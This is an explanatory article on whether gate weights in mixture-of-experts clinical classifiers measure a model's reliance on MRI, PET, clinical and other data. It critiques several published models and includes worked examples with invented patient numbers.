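# Gate weights as explanations in multimodal clinical classifiers: what they show about a model's reliance on each data source

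## What a gate over modality experts is, and what it means to rely on a modality

Multimodal clinical classifiers are machine-learning models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome from several kinds of patient data, or modalities, such as brain scans, laboratory values and clinical notes. In one common design, the mixture of experts, the model consists of several sub-models (the experts) and a small network (the gate) that computes how much weight each expert's output gets for each patient. Authors often present these weights as the reason for a prediction, writing, for example, that the model relied mostly on PET scans for a particular patient. Whether such a claim is true depends on what the weights multiply and on what "relied" means.

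### One patient, three experts and a gate

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 whose family has noticed that she repeats herself. Her memory clinic holds a structural MRI scan, which shows the volume of her brain regions; an amyloid PET scan, which shows deposits of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease; and clinical data, here her age, her schooling and her score on a cognitive test. The task is to separate Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing. In the simplest gated classifier each modality has its own expert, and the output is a weighted sum:

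y = Σₖ wₖ(x) fₖ(xₖ)

Here x is the patient's whole record and xₖ is the part from modality k. The expert for that modality, fₖ, outputs a score fₖ(xₖ), which is positive if it favours Alzheimer's disease and negative if it counts against it. The model multiplies that score by the gate weight wₖ(x). The sum of these products over MRI, PET and clinical data is y, which a fixed function converts into a probability. With more than two possible diagnoses, each expert outputs one score per diagnosis, and the model usually multiplies all of an expert's scores by the same gate weight.

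In the formula, the PET expert's score depends only on the PET scan, but its weight depends on x, the whole record. A low cognitive score can therefore raise or lower the weight on PET even when the scan stays the same.

The gate first computes a raw score sₖ(x) for each expert, which can be any number, and then passes the raw scores through a function known as softmax:

wₖ(x) = exp(sₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x))

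The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. Only differences between raw scores matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every weight unchanged. A gate weight is therefore relative, so the weight on MRI can fall simply because the raw score for PET has risen.

### Where the design comes from

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, published by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues in 1991, introduced the mixture of experts to stop a single network from confusing different subtasks, not to combine data sources. It divided the training cases among several small networks, called experts. The test problem was to tell four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers, and every expert received the same two acoustic measurements. During training, different experts specialised in different pairs of vowels, and in every simulation all but two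 or three experts ended up with weights of practically zero. Because all the experts used the same data source, a weight showed which expert suited the case but could not show which data source mattered.

The gate's input could also differ from the experts'. In a companion paper, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan trained a system to identify an object or to locate it on a simulated retina. The experts received the image and a signal indicating which task to perform, while the gate received only the signal.

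Gating between modalities came later. An early example is the gated multimodal unit, which Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues built to predict a film's genres from its poster and plot summary (*Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, 2017). The unit computes an internal feature from each source and blends the two in proportions z and 1 − z, where the gate computes z from both sources. Arevalo and colleagues describe the unit as closely related to the mixture of experts, but it combines features inside the network, while a mixture of experts usually combines finished predictions.

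Arevalo and colleagues also read the gate as evidence of influence, and they tested that reading on artificial data. In each artificial case, a hidden switch decided which of two inputs carried information about the class, and the other input was noise. The trained gate's values correlated perfectly with the switch. This result supports their reading, but the test was easy because one input was useless in every case, so there was a single right answer. There is no single right answer for a patient whose MRI and PET scans both carry information. The results on real films were less clear. The gate gave more weight to the poster for animation and family films, and the researchers took this to agree with the better results of image-only models in those genres. It does agree for animation, where the F-score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) was 0.61 from posters and 0.43 from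 text. For family films, the text-only model was slightly better, at 0.50 to 0.46.

Clinical researchers have since taken up the design widely. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert*, a survey by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists 30 multimodal methods, seven of them medical, and names interpretable routing as an open problem. *NeuroMoE* (Raza, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical clinical case, a model trained on 113 people who had Parkinson's disease, a sleep disorder that often precedes it, or neither. The model has separate experts for three kinds of MRI and one for clinical and blood measurements. The gate sets the weights from clinical features, which the researchers say lets the model tailor its predictions to the patient. If so, the clinical data affect the result both through their own expert and through the weights on all the others.

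### Why authors read the weights as explanations

Gate weights are appealing as explanations partly because the model already computes them to make a prediction, so they take no extra work. The model in *I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025), tested on Alzheimer's and intensive-care data among others, produces both its prediction and the weights in a single pass through the network. Testing what happens when a scan is missing takes at least one more pass per scan, and someone has to decide what to replace the scan with.

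The weights are also specific to each patient, unlike a ranking of variables for a whole cohort, and clinicians are used to reasoning about individuals in this way. *Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis via Multimodal Fusion of Regional Brain Experts* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two experts for each of 14 brain regions, one for MRI and one for amyloid PET, plus a single expert for demographic data, and shows the weights for individual people. The largest weight fell on the temporal lobe in PET for a cognitively normal person, while the emphasis shifted to deep temporal structures in MRI for a patient with Alzheimer's disease.

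The gate's weights sum to one because softmax outputs always do, even in a network with random parameters. They are shares of the gate's own total, and although they look like percentages of the decision, nothing in the formula makes them shares of the prediction. They are also always positive, so a weight of 0.6 on PET is compatible with a PET score that counts for or against the disease. Zhuang and colleagues call the weights "a direct, probabilistic measure of feature importance", but the word "probabilistic" had a firmer basis in 1991, when the training procedure treated the gate's outputs as the probabilities of choosing each expert. Zhuang and colleagues, like Xin and colleagues, train on the blended sum instead of choosing an expert at random.

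### Four meanings of "which modality mattered?"

A clinician who asks which modality mattered for the 71-year-old could be asking for any of four things.

- **Gate weight:** where did the gate put its weight? The answer is wₖ(x).
- **Contribution:** what did each expert add to the score? The answer is the product wₖ(x) fₖ(xₖ), the term that actually enters the sum.
- **Reliance:** how would this model's prediction for this patient change without the information in the modality?
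- **Diagnostic information:** how much does the modality reveal about the disease, whether or not this model makes use of it?

The answers can differ, and in published work they sometimes do. Xin and colleagues separate weight from contribution in their worked example, which is about a film rather than a patient. They plot each expert's score for the label "animation", then the weights, then the products of the two. One expert's score is negative, so the more weight it receives, the more it counts against the label. A chart of the weights alone would not show this. For whole datasets, however, they summarise only the weights.

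The Alzheimer's model of Zhuang and colleagues shows a wider gap. They trained and tested it on 1,530 participants in a large North American imaging study, with three possible diagnoses. Averaged over the test participants, the MRI experts received slightly more weight than the PET experts. The paper calls these averages "expert contributions", although they include only the gate weights and not the experts' outputs, and a figure caption equates darker colours with greater "model reliance". The researchers also retrained the model on fewer modalities. Accuracy was 0.657 with all modalities, 0.592 without PET, 0.610 without MRI, 0.624 with PET alone and 0.568 with MRI alone.

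The gate gives MRI more weight, but the retraining results favour PET. The difference between losing PET and losing MRI is small, within the spread of about 0.02 over ten random splits of the data, but the difference between the two single-modality models is more than twice that spread. The weights and the retraining results are compatible because retraining measures diagnostic information. A model trained without PET can learn to extract more from MRI, so its accuracy reveals little about how the original model uses a PET scan when it has one. Zhuang and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance by withholding one type of scan from the already trained model. The F-score, 0.664 on complete data, stayed above 0.50 with either scan missing. However, this score measures performance across a group and doesn't show how far any one patient's prediction moved.

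A doctor who hears "the model relied mostly on PET for this patient" will expect that a different PET scan could have produced a different answer. Reliance in this sense is how much a trained model's prediction for a given patient changes when someone removes or replaces the information in one modality, while the model and the rest of the patient's record stay the same. If x′ is the patient's record x with a reference input, such as an average scan, in place of the PET scan, reliance on PET is the size of y(x) − y(x′). This value depends on the reference input, so a reliance figure means little unless the reference input is named.

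Number the modalities 1 for MRI, 2 for PET and 3 for clinical data, and the gate equation shows where this change comes from:

y(x) − y(x′) = [w₂(x) f₂(x₂) − w₂(x′) f₂(x₂′)] + [w₁(x) − w₁(x′)] f₁(x₁) + [w₃(x) − w₃(x′)] f₃(x₃)

The first bracket is the change in the PET term itself. The other two arise because the gate also takes the PET scan as input, so replacing the scan may also shift the weights on MRI and clinical data. Reliance equals the PET contribution, w₂(x) f₂(x₂), if the replacement does not change the gate's weights and the PET expert outputs exactly zero for the stand-in. The architecture guarantees neither condition. The gate weight is a less direct measure of reliance than the PET contribution because it omits the expert's score.

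### Faithful and plausible explanations

The terms for judging such explanations come from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

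Suppose the clinic's software shows the neurologist a bar chart of the gate weights for the 71-year-old: PET 70 per cent, MRI 20, clinical data 10. Her amyloid scan is positive and the model predicts Alzheimer's disease, so the chart looks medically plausible. Suppose also that the PET expert learned very little in training and outputs nearly the same score for everybody, and that the gate hardly responds to the scan. Replacing her scan with another patient's negative one would not change the prediction. The clinical expert has only a tenth of the weight, but its scores are large enough to determine the prediction, and they are large because she did poorly on a cognitive test that she took in her second language. The neurologist would discount the prediction if they knew it rested on that test. Having seen the chart, they instead take the prediction for a reading of the scan, and so count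 the scan as evidence twice, once directly and once through the prediction.

This case is invented, but it is consistent with the gate equation. The bar chart reports the gate weights accurately. It becomes unfaithful when someone reads or captions it as an account of reliance. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

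Gate weights are part of the model's own computation, unlike an explanation constructed afterwards, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring faithfulness from this. They argue that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention weights, the internal weights that language models place on words, which researchers treated as self-explanatory until later tests cast doubt on them. One such test, erasure, deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as most important and checks whether the decision changes. Reliance applies the same idea to a whole modality.

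They also argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because a person who could recognise the right explanation would already understand the model. This argument applies to how clinical researchers defend their weights. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, point out that their gate favours temporal and deep brain regions, which agrees with known markers of Alzheimer's disease, but this agreement is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also read high PET weights on the brainstem and the corpus callosum as "strong molecular cues", and it is unclear which pattern of weights would have counted against the model.

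Gate weights don't have to be judged faithful or unfaithful in general. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the inputs. For a gate, that region might be a group of patients. The weights could match the model's reliance on each modality closely for patients with clearly positive PET scans but poorly for those with borderline scans, for whom a doctor is most likely to consult the explanation.

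## Identifying what the gate weighs in a clinical model

The gate equation for the 71-year-old assumes that each expert receives a single modality and outputs a finished score. Published clinical models often break one or both of these assumptions, and then a weight labelled "PET" may multiply something other than a score based on PET alone. Anyone assessing such a model should therefore first find out what each weight multiplies and what data the gate receives.

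A paper's methods section usually shows what the gate weighs, in the equation for the final output and the description of the gate, but these can be incomplete or contradict each other. Someone with access to the trained model can check them by replacing one modality at a time with another patient's data, keeping the rest of the record unchanged, and noting which expert outputs and which weights change. If a new MRI scan changes the output of an expert labelled "clinical", that expert receives MRI information. A few patients are enough, because the check only shows which parts of the model are connected, not how much each connection matters.

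### Weights on the predictions of single-modality experts

NeuroMoE, the Parkinson's model from the previous section, is the closest to the gate equation. Raza and colleagues trained it to separate 41 people with Parkinson's disease, 44 with REM sleep behaviour disorder and 28 healthy controls. Three of its experts each receive one kind of MRI: anatomical, diffusion (which shows the brain's white-matter connections) and functional (recorded while participants tapped the fingers of the left hand). A fourth receives clinical scores together with three blood measurements. Each expert outputs three numbers, one per class, and the model adds them up:

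P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄

Here Pᵢ is the prediction of expert i and wᵢ is its gate weight, so the weight on the diffusion expert multiplies a prediction made from the diffusion scan alone. In the paper's overview, however, Raza and colleagues say the model combines internal features from the experts and passes them to a final classifier, in which case the weights would not multiply predictions. The equation is probably right, because it is more specific and agrees with the detailed account of the experts.

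The gate's input needs the same care. Raza and colleagues describe the gate as computing its weights from clinical features in three places, and once, more loosely, as selecting experts based on "the input features". On balance the paper supports the clinical-only version, although it doesn't list the variables that the gate receives or specify whether the blood measurements are among them. If this version is correct, every weight is a function of the clinical data c and of nothing else:

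P = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) Pᵢ(xᵢ)

Because the gate receives only the clinical data, two people with the same clinical data get the same weight on diffusion MRI, even if one scan is normal and the other is badly abnormal or blurred by movement. A weight of 0.4 on the diffusion expert means that training led the gate to favour that expert for people with this clinical profile. It does not show that this person's scan was informative.

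This arrangement makes reliance on the scans easier to measure. Replacing the diffusion scan x₂ with a reference input x₂′ leaves all four weights unchanged, so the prediction changes by exactly w₂(c)[P₂(x₂) − P₂(x₂′)]. Replacing the clinical data changes the weights as well as the clinical expert's prediction, so the weight on that expert may understate how much the model depends on clinical data.

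The clinical data in this study are also unusually closely tied to the diagnosis. They include a sleep study result, which was positive in 42 of the 44 people with the sleep disorder and in none of the controls, and a disease stage, which was zero for everyone outside the Parkinson's group. Judging by these group summaries, the two variables together would separate nearly all the participants by diagnosis. The gate may therefore be able to weight the imaging experts according to the likely diagnosis before any scan enters the calculation. The summaries call for some caution, because the average motor score they list is much worse for the people with the sleep disorder than for those with Parkinson's disease (63.9 against 29.8), although the study had ruled out parkinsonism in the former.

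Raza and colleagues conclude that the gate lets clinicians trace a decision back to the modalities behind it, but their evidence is about the group rather than individual decisions. The average weights are nearly even, with slightly more on the clinical and blood expert, which they consider natural because clinical information usually guides the reading of an MRI scan. This only compares the weights with clinical expectation, and the comparison is weaker still because a training penalty pushes the average weights towards a quarter each. When they removed parts of the model, accuracy fell from 82.5 per cent to 75.1 without the clinical and blood data, and to between 77.3 and 78.1 without one of the three kinds of MRI. The test set was a fifth of 113 people, or about 23, so each person accounts for more than four percentage points, and differences of less than one point cannot rank the kinds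 of MRI. All these accuracy figures are also optimistic, because the researchers selected the best version of the model by its accuracy on the test set.

Removing the gate lowered accuracy the most, to 65.2 per cent. The weighting evidently helps the model, but this result doesn't show whether the weights for any one person match the model's reliance on each modality. Raza and colleagues did not test individual weights by intervention, and leave the influence of clinical features on the weights to future work.

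### Nested weights over modalities and brain regions

MREF-AD, the Alzheimer's model of Zhuang and colleagues, divides each modality further. It has 29 experts, two for each of 14 brain regions and one for demographic data. The imaging experts receive tables of measurements instead of images, with amyloid levels for PET and the volumes of brain structures for MRI. The gate multiplies each expert's scores for normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease by that expert's weight.

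Zhuang and colleagues define the weight in two levels. For expert m, which belongs to modality k,

gₘ = w_mod(k) × w_reg(m)

The modality weights sum to one over MRI, PET and demographics, and the regional weights sum to one within each modality. If PET receives 0.3 and the temporal lobe receives 0.5 within PET, the model multiplies the temporal PET expert's scores by their product, 0.15. A clinician who sees a chart of only the regional weights could easily mistake the 0.5 for half of the total weight.

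The main results, however, come from a flat gate, which applies one softmax over all 29 experts. Zhuang and colleagues chose it because it reached an accuracy of 0.657, against 0.634 for the nested gate. The flat gate has no modality weights. A reader can calculate a weight for PET by adding up the weights of the 14 PET experts, but this total does not mean the same thing as the modality weight in the nested equation.

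The difference is clearest when the gate gives every option the same raw score. The nested version would assign a third of the weight to each modality. The flat version would assign 14/29, or 48 per cent, to MRI, the same to PET, and only 3 per cent to demographics. Demographics would get almost ten times as much weight in the nested version, simply because the researchers divided the brain into 14 regions and left the demographic data whole. The totals for MRI and PET can be compared fairly because both have the same number of experts, but comparing either with demographics requires taking these starting values into account.

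With the flat gate, a region's score in one modality also affects the weights in other modalities. If the raw score for the brainstem in PET rises, the weights of all 28 other experts fall, including those for MRI. In the nested version, the same rise would only move weight from other PET regions to the brainstem.

The gate's input is less clear. The equations start from the raw scores, and Zhuang and colleagues don't specify what data these scores are computed from, apart from indicators of which modalities are available. The gate must receive some patient data, because the weights differ between patients, but it is unclear whether a different PET scan would change the weight on an MRI expert. A tester can check this in the public code. The tester should also check whether the random noise added to the raw scores stops after training, because otherwise the same patient would get slightly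 different weights on every run.

Zhuang and colleagues support their reading of the weights mainly by its agreement with known markers of the disease, which tests plausibility. One of their experiments does intervene on the gate, by keeping only the experts with the largest weights, an option they also offer for clinics with little computing power. With three experts per patient, accuracy was 0.642, within the spread of the full model's results, and with one expert it was 0.589. This suggests that a few highly weighted experts are enough for most of the model's performance. But five experts did worse than three (0.620), which is hard to explain if the weights rank the experts correctly. They also did not test three experts chosen at random, which might have done nearly as well because measurements from different regions of the same brain overlap so much.

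### Weights on vectors that a transformer has already mixed

In NeuroMoE and MREF-AD, each weighted term at least comes from a known source. This isn't true of the model in *Interpretable multimodal PET/CT-EHR fusion via mixture-of-experts for prognostic stratification* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study included 187 people with mantle cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, at three Chinese hospitals. The model uses a PET/CT scan taken before treatment and the text of the health record to estimate the risk that the disease will progress. A separately trained copy estimates the risk of death.

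The experts in this model produce lists of numbers (vectors) that describe the data, and no predictions. Two image networks and a set of standard tumour measurements, each applied separately to PET and to CT, give six groups of features, and a medical language model gives a seventh from the text. The model condenses each group g into one vector, z_g. Two further steps follow:

(z̃₁, …, z̃₇) = T(z₁, …, z₇)

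u = Σ_g π_g z̃_g

T is a transformer, a network that updates each vector using information from the others. The gate computes the weights π_g from the refined vectors z̃_g, and a linear layer turns the combined vector u into a risk score. Each weight therefore multiplies z̃_g, which may contain information from all seven groups, rather than z_g, which came from group g alone.

A simplified case with two groups shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the refined PET vector is 0.4 z_PET + 0.6 z_text, the refined text vector is 0.1 z_PET + 0.9 z_text, and the gate gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Then

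u = 0.8(0.4 z_PET + 0.6 z_text) + 0.2(0.1 z_PET + 0.9 z_text) = 0.34 z_PET + 0.66 z_text

The position labelled "PET" has 80 per cent of the weight, but the original PET vector enters the result with a coefficient of 0.34. A real transformer has no such coefficients, because the mixing proportions change from patient to patient and non-linear steps follow. Transformers usually add each vector's earlier value back in, so the PET position probably keeps a good deal of PET information, but the equations don't guarantee a minimum amount.

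The modalities share information even before they reach the transformer. Physicians outlined the tumours on the PET images, and the CT measurements come from the same outlines, so they depend partly on PET. The software that prepares the text looks for headings such as "Findings" and "Impression", which are typical of imaging reports, and some of the text may describe the same scan that the image networks process. Someone who wants to know how the prediction would change without the PET scan has to decide whether to also remove any information from it in the CT measurements and the text.

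Jiang and colleagues treat the weights as a measure of how much each expert group contributes to a decision. Averaged over all patients, PET and CT had similar weights in the model for death, PET had more weight than CT in the model for progression, and text had little weight in either. Most of the weight falls on imaging, which they say agrees with clinical expectation. However, imaging occupies six of the seven positions, so a gate that had learned nothing and weighted every position equally would still put 86 per cent of the weight on imaging.

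Jiang and colleagues also compared models restricted to imaging or to text. Imaging alone did clearly better than text alone, and adding text to imaging helped, especially for progression, where the weight on text was also higher. This is better evidence than the weights' agreement with expectation, but it concerns how much diagnostic information each source holds rather than how much the model relies on it. Because the comparison groups PET and CT together, it cannot test whether PET matters more than CT for progression. They did not replace a modality for individual patients and compare the change in predicted risk with the weights.

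### Weights over interaction experts

Some designers do not restrict each expert to one modality, because such experts cannot represent information that appears only when a model combines modalities. In *I2MoE*, Xin and colleagues give every expert all the modalities and train each one to capture a kind of interaction. Each modality has a uniqueness expert, and the model adds one redundancy expert for information the modalities share and one synergy expert for information that emerges from their combination. Their Alzheimer's data, with 2,380 samples, cover four modalities (MRI, genetic, clinical and biospecimen data, such as proteins in spinal fluid), so the model has six experts. Their intensive-care data, with 9,003 records, cover three (laboratory values, notes and diagnostic codes), so it has five. The gate takes features from all the modalities as input, and the model multiplies each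 expert's prediction by its gate weight, as in the gate equation.

What makes an expert that receives everything the "MRI expert" is an extra term in training. For each expert, the model computes a prediction ŷ⁽⁰⁾ from the complete data and further predictions ŷ⁽ʲ⁾ with the features of modality j replaced by a random vector. With d for the distance between two predictions and cos for their similarity, the losses that training tries to make small are:

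- **Uniqueness expert for modality i:** the average over all other modalities j of max(0, d(ŷ⁽⁰⁾, ŷ⁽ʲ⁾) − d(ŷ⁽⁰⁾, ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾) + margin). Replacing modality i should change the prediction more than replacing any other.
- **Synergy expert:** the average over j of cos(ŷ⁽⁰⁾, ŷ⁽ʲ⁾). Replacing any modality should change the prediction as much as possible.
- **Redundancy expert:** the average over j of 1 − cos(ŷ⁽⁰⁾, ŷ⁽ʲ⁾). Replacing any single modality should change the prediction as little as possible.

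The full training objective is the ordinary loss for wrong diagnoses plus the average of these losses multiplied by a constant. The experts' names therefore describe training targets, which the trained experts may not meet. Even an expert that meets its target may use other modalities, because the uniqueness loss is zero once modality i matters more than the others by the chosen margin. An "MRI" expert, for example, may still respond to the clinical data.

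The synergy loss constrains an expert less, because an expert can satisfy it without any interaction between the scans. Suppose an expert simply adds a score for MRI to a score for PET, giving +1 to each real scan and −3 to anything that looks like a random vector. Its total is 2 with both scans and −2 with either one replaced. The prediction reverses each time, which lowers the loss, even though neither scan affects how the other counts. Whether trained experts behave like this is an empirical question, but a low synergy loss does not rule it out.

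Xin and colleagues link their losses to a theory that splits information about an outcome into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The losses in that argument compare predictions with the true outcome, but those in the complete training objective only compare an expert's predictions with each other. The experts' names are therefore safest as descriptions of how each expert responds to random replacement. The choice of replacement also affects accuracy, which on the Alzheimer's data was 65.1 per cent with random vectors, 59.9 with averages and 59.5 with zeros. The expert labelled "synergy" would also differ between models trained with these three replacements.

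Xin and colleagues perturb the modalities throughout training but do not use perturbations afterwards to check the weights. They interpret the fairly even weights on the Alzheimer's data as balanced contributions from all the experts, but that would follow only if the experts' scores were of similar size. They also report a human evaluation of explanations for individual cases, which can show only that the explanations are plausible.

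### Why the weight on a synergy expert has no owner

A gate weight of 0.4 on a synergy expert for MRI and PET applies to the two scans together, so it does not show that each scan accounts for 0.2. Suppose that this expert outputs 2 for the 71-year-old when both scans are present and 0 when a reference input replaces either or both, and that the gate's weights stay fixed. The expert contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 when both scans are present. Replacing either scan removes the whole 0.8, so the two effects add up to 1.6, which is twice the expert's contribution.

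One further rule that can settle the division is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a modality's effect over every order of adding the modalities. Here it gives 0.4 to each scan. If the expert instead output 1 from the MRI scan alone, the gate weight and the patient's score would stay the same, but the Shapley values would become 0.6 for MRI and 0.2 for PET. The division under this rule therefore depends on what the expert would output for incomplete data, information the gate weight doesn't contain.

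When the gate gives weight to a redundancy expert, replacing the scans one at a time can fail to show that the model relies on them. If the expert works as intended, replacing one scan leaves its output unchanged because the other carries the same information, but replacing both could still change the diagnosis.

### Interaction experts for brain tumours

*PathMoE* (Yu, Nguyen et al., 2026) applies the I2MoE design to brain tumours in children and young adults, using 199 cases in four classes. The three modalities are microscope slides, the pathologist's written description and a graph that links each cell nucleus to its nearest neighbours. Software derives the graph from the slide, so all three describe the same tissue. The model's five experts are a uniqueness expert for each modality, a synergy expert and a redundancy expert.

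Yu and colleagues show weights for four tumours that PathMoE got right and a baseline model using only slides got wrong. They list the weights for the slide, text and graph experts but omit those for synergy and redundancy. For one low-grade tumour, the listed weights are 0.233, 0.181 and 0.144. Since all five weights must sum to one, synergy and redundancy together account for the remaining 0.442. In the other three cases, they account for between 0.40 and 0.43. The listed weights therefore leave out about two-fifths of the total, and this share can't be attributed to any single data source.

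The weights on the graph range from 0.144 to 0.210 in these cases. Yu and colleagues call them non-trivial and infer that the arrangement of cells contributed meaningfully to correcting the errors. But a gate with no preference among five experts would give each 0.2, so the graph received about that much or less. They also compare the cases with a neuropathologist's reasons for the correct diagnosis, many of which concern the layout of the tissue, and this makes their account more plausible. Replacing the graph in each case and checking whether the error returned would have tested it directly.

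Their comparison of models trained on different modalities shows why it is hard to divide credit among the modalities. With the combining method that gave the best results, adding the graph to the slides lowered the F-score, averaged over the classes, from 0.762 to 0.691, while adding it to slides and text together raised it from 0.763 to 0.799. But the graph also helped without the text when the model used a different combining method (0.618 to 0.708), and when the first method was applied to a second, public set of tumours (0.668 to 0.709). How much the graph adds therefore depends on the other modalities, the combining method and the data. Some of the variation may be noise, because the largest changes among the hospital's own cases were in ependymoma, the class on which every model did worst.

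Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM³oE*, use tumours from the same hospital but only two modalities as input, slide and graph, and hence four experts. Each expert first estimates features that pathologists recognise, such as how densely packed the cells are or whether a certain protein is present, and then outputs its scores for the diagnoses. A second pathway lets information reach these scores without passing through the named features. The researchers define the experts by adding noise to a modality instead of replacing it:

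Lₑ = Σₘ sₑₘ D(pₑ ‖ pₑₘ)

D measures how much expert e's prediction changes when modality m is noisy. The sign sₑₘ is −1 if the expert should respond to that modality and +1 if it should not. The slide expert has −1 for slides and +1 for the graph, the synergy expert has −1 for both, and the redundancy expert has +1 for both. As in I2MoE, every expert receives both modalities and is trained toward these targets.

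The graph expert's average weight was more than half for both high-grade tumours (0.562) and low-grade ones (0.527). The synergy expert's average weight was 0.289 for non-glial tumours, at least twice its average in the other classes. Wang and colleagues find that these patterns fit what is known of the tumours' appearance under the microscope. But when they removed the graph altogether, the average F-score fell only from 0.747 to 0.738. This small drop is compatible with the graph expert's large weights, because retraining can compensate for a missing modality, as in the Alzheimer's model, and because the "graph" expert also receives the slide. Together, though, the two findings give little support to the claim that the diagnosis of a high-grade tumour depended mostly on the cell graph.

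Wang and colleagues also warn that "high gate weight does not imply broad concept coverage". The graph expert had the most weight overall but was near or below chance at recognising dense cells and dividing cells, while the redundancy and synergy experts recognised both fairly well. An explanation that lists the named features of the most heavily weighted expert could therefore describe that expert poorly. In one high-grade tumour, five of the six features with the largest contributions matched a neuropathologist's reasoning. The sixth was increased cell division, which the model gave a probability of about 2 per cent, although the pathology report had recorded six dividing cells in ten microscope fields. This comparison again tests plausibility, and the researchers leave to future work experiments that remove a feature and measure the effect.

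### What each design permits before further testing

The table gives the strongest statement about one patient that each design supports from the weights alone. The numbers in the statements are invented.

| Design | What the weight multiplies | What the gate takes as input | Strongest statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-modality experts (NeuroMoE) | A prediction from one kind of data | Clinical features, according to the paper | "For people with this clinical profile, the model multiplies the diffusion-MRI expert's prediction by 0.4." |
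| Experts for regions within modalities (MREF-AD) | Scores from one brain region in one modality | Unspecified patient data and indicators of availability | "The 14 PET experts together received 0.55 of the weight; a gate without preferences would give them 0.48." |
| Mixed vectors (mantle cell lymphoma model) | A vector that may contain information from every source | All the mixed vectors | "The three positions that began as PET features received 0.5 of the weight." |
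| Interaction experts (I2MoE, PathMoE, ConceptM3oE) | A prediction from an expert that receives every modality | Features from all modalities | "The expert trained to respond to changes in any modality received 0.3 of the weight." |

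## Calculating a modality's contribution from its gate weight

When each expert uses only one modality, a modality's contribution is its gate weight multiplied by its expert's score. Ranking modalities by contribution can reverse their ranking by gate weight.

The example is again the 71-year-old at the memory clinic, with new invented numbers. Her amyloid PET scan is positive, her MRI scan is nearly normal for her age, and this time she did well on the cognitive test. Each expert outputs the log-odds of Alzheimer's disease, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease). A log-odds of zero means that disease and no disease are equally likely.

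| Modality | Gate weight | Expert's score | Contribution | Total score without it | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PET | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.44 |
| Clinical data | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The contributions add up to 0.42, which the function 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) converts to a probability of about 0.60. MRI has the largest weight, twice that of PET, but makes the smallest contribution, a fifth of PET's, because the MRI expert's output for this patient is close to zero.

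Contributions are easier to read in log-odds, with their signs, than as percentages of the total. Here the percentages would be 29 per cent for MRI, 143 for PET and −71 for clinical data. Percentages also become unstable when the total is near zero. If the PET score were 0.7 instead of 2.0, the total would be 0.03 and MRI's share would be 400 per cent, even though its contribution had not changed. When a model chooses among several diagnoses, the useful quantity is an expert's contribution to the difference between two diagnoses' scores, because adding the same amount to every diagnosis's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

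### Contributions when experts output vectors

Weight and contribution also differ in language models, where attention weights multiply vectors that represent words or parts of words (tokens). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the weights and the vector lengths in the language model BERT. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights but had short vectors, so it added little to the output. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker and close to zero for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for an earlier idea that BERT puts weight on the marker when there is no useful information to collect. A clinical gate could work similarly. The weight of 0.6 on the 71-year-old's MRI expert adds little to her score, but it leaves only 0.4 for the two experts with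 strong predictions, which keeps the overall prediction near even odds.

Vector length ignores direction, and two long vectors can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore define the contribution of a vector vₖ to the sum u as

cₖ = wₖ × (‖vₖ‖ / ‖u‖) × cos(vₖ, u)

The second factor is the vector's length relative to the sum's. The cosine is positive if the vector points the same way as the sum and negative if it points against it. These contributions add up to one. With a single score per expert, the formula gives the shares calculated above, including the negative one.

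In one large language model, the weights alone explained 5.5 per cent of the variation in these contributions, or 45 per cent when the first token of each text was excluded. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ranked tokens by several measures in four models, set the vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse each model predicted text. At every removal rate, ranking by contribution identified important and dispensable tokens better than ranking by raw weight. This is good evidence for multiplying before ranking, although those models sum over hundreds of tokens, while a clinical gate sums over a handful of experts.

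If a linear layer with coefficients β follows the weighted sum, as in the lymphoma model from the previous section, the calculation is more direct. The risk score is then a constant plus the sum of π_g (β · z̃_g), and each term in the sum is the exact contribution of one position. These terms still can't be assigned to individual modalities, because the transformer has already mixed the vectors.

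### Why removing MRI raises the score

The last two columns of the patient's table come from removing one expert and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. Without MRI, the weights on PET and clinical data become 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.75 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 3.0 = 0.75. Without PET, the score is negative and the diagnosis changes. A softmax gate rescales the weights this way automatically if someone deletes one raw score and leaves the others unchanged.

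Removing MRI raises the score from 0.42 to 0.75, although its contribution was positive. The general formula explains why:

y − y₋ₖ = wₖ (fₖ − y) / (1 − wₖ)

Here y₋ₖ is the score without expert k. The sign depends on whether the expert's score is above or below the overall score y, not on whether it is above zero. A gated prediction is a weighted average, so MRI's score of 0.2, although positive, makes the overall score of 0.42 lower than it would be without MRI.

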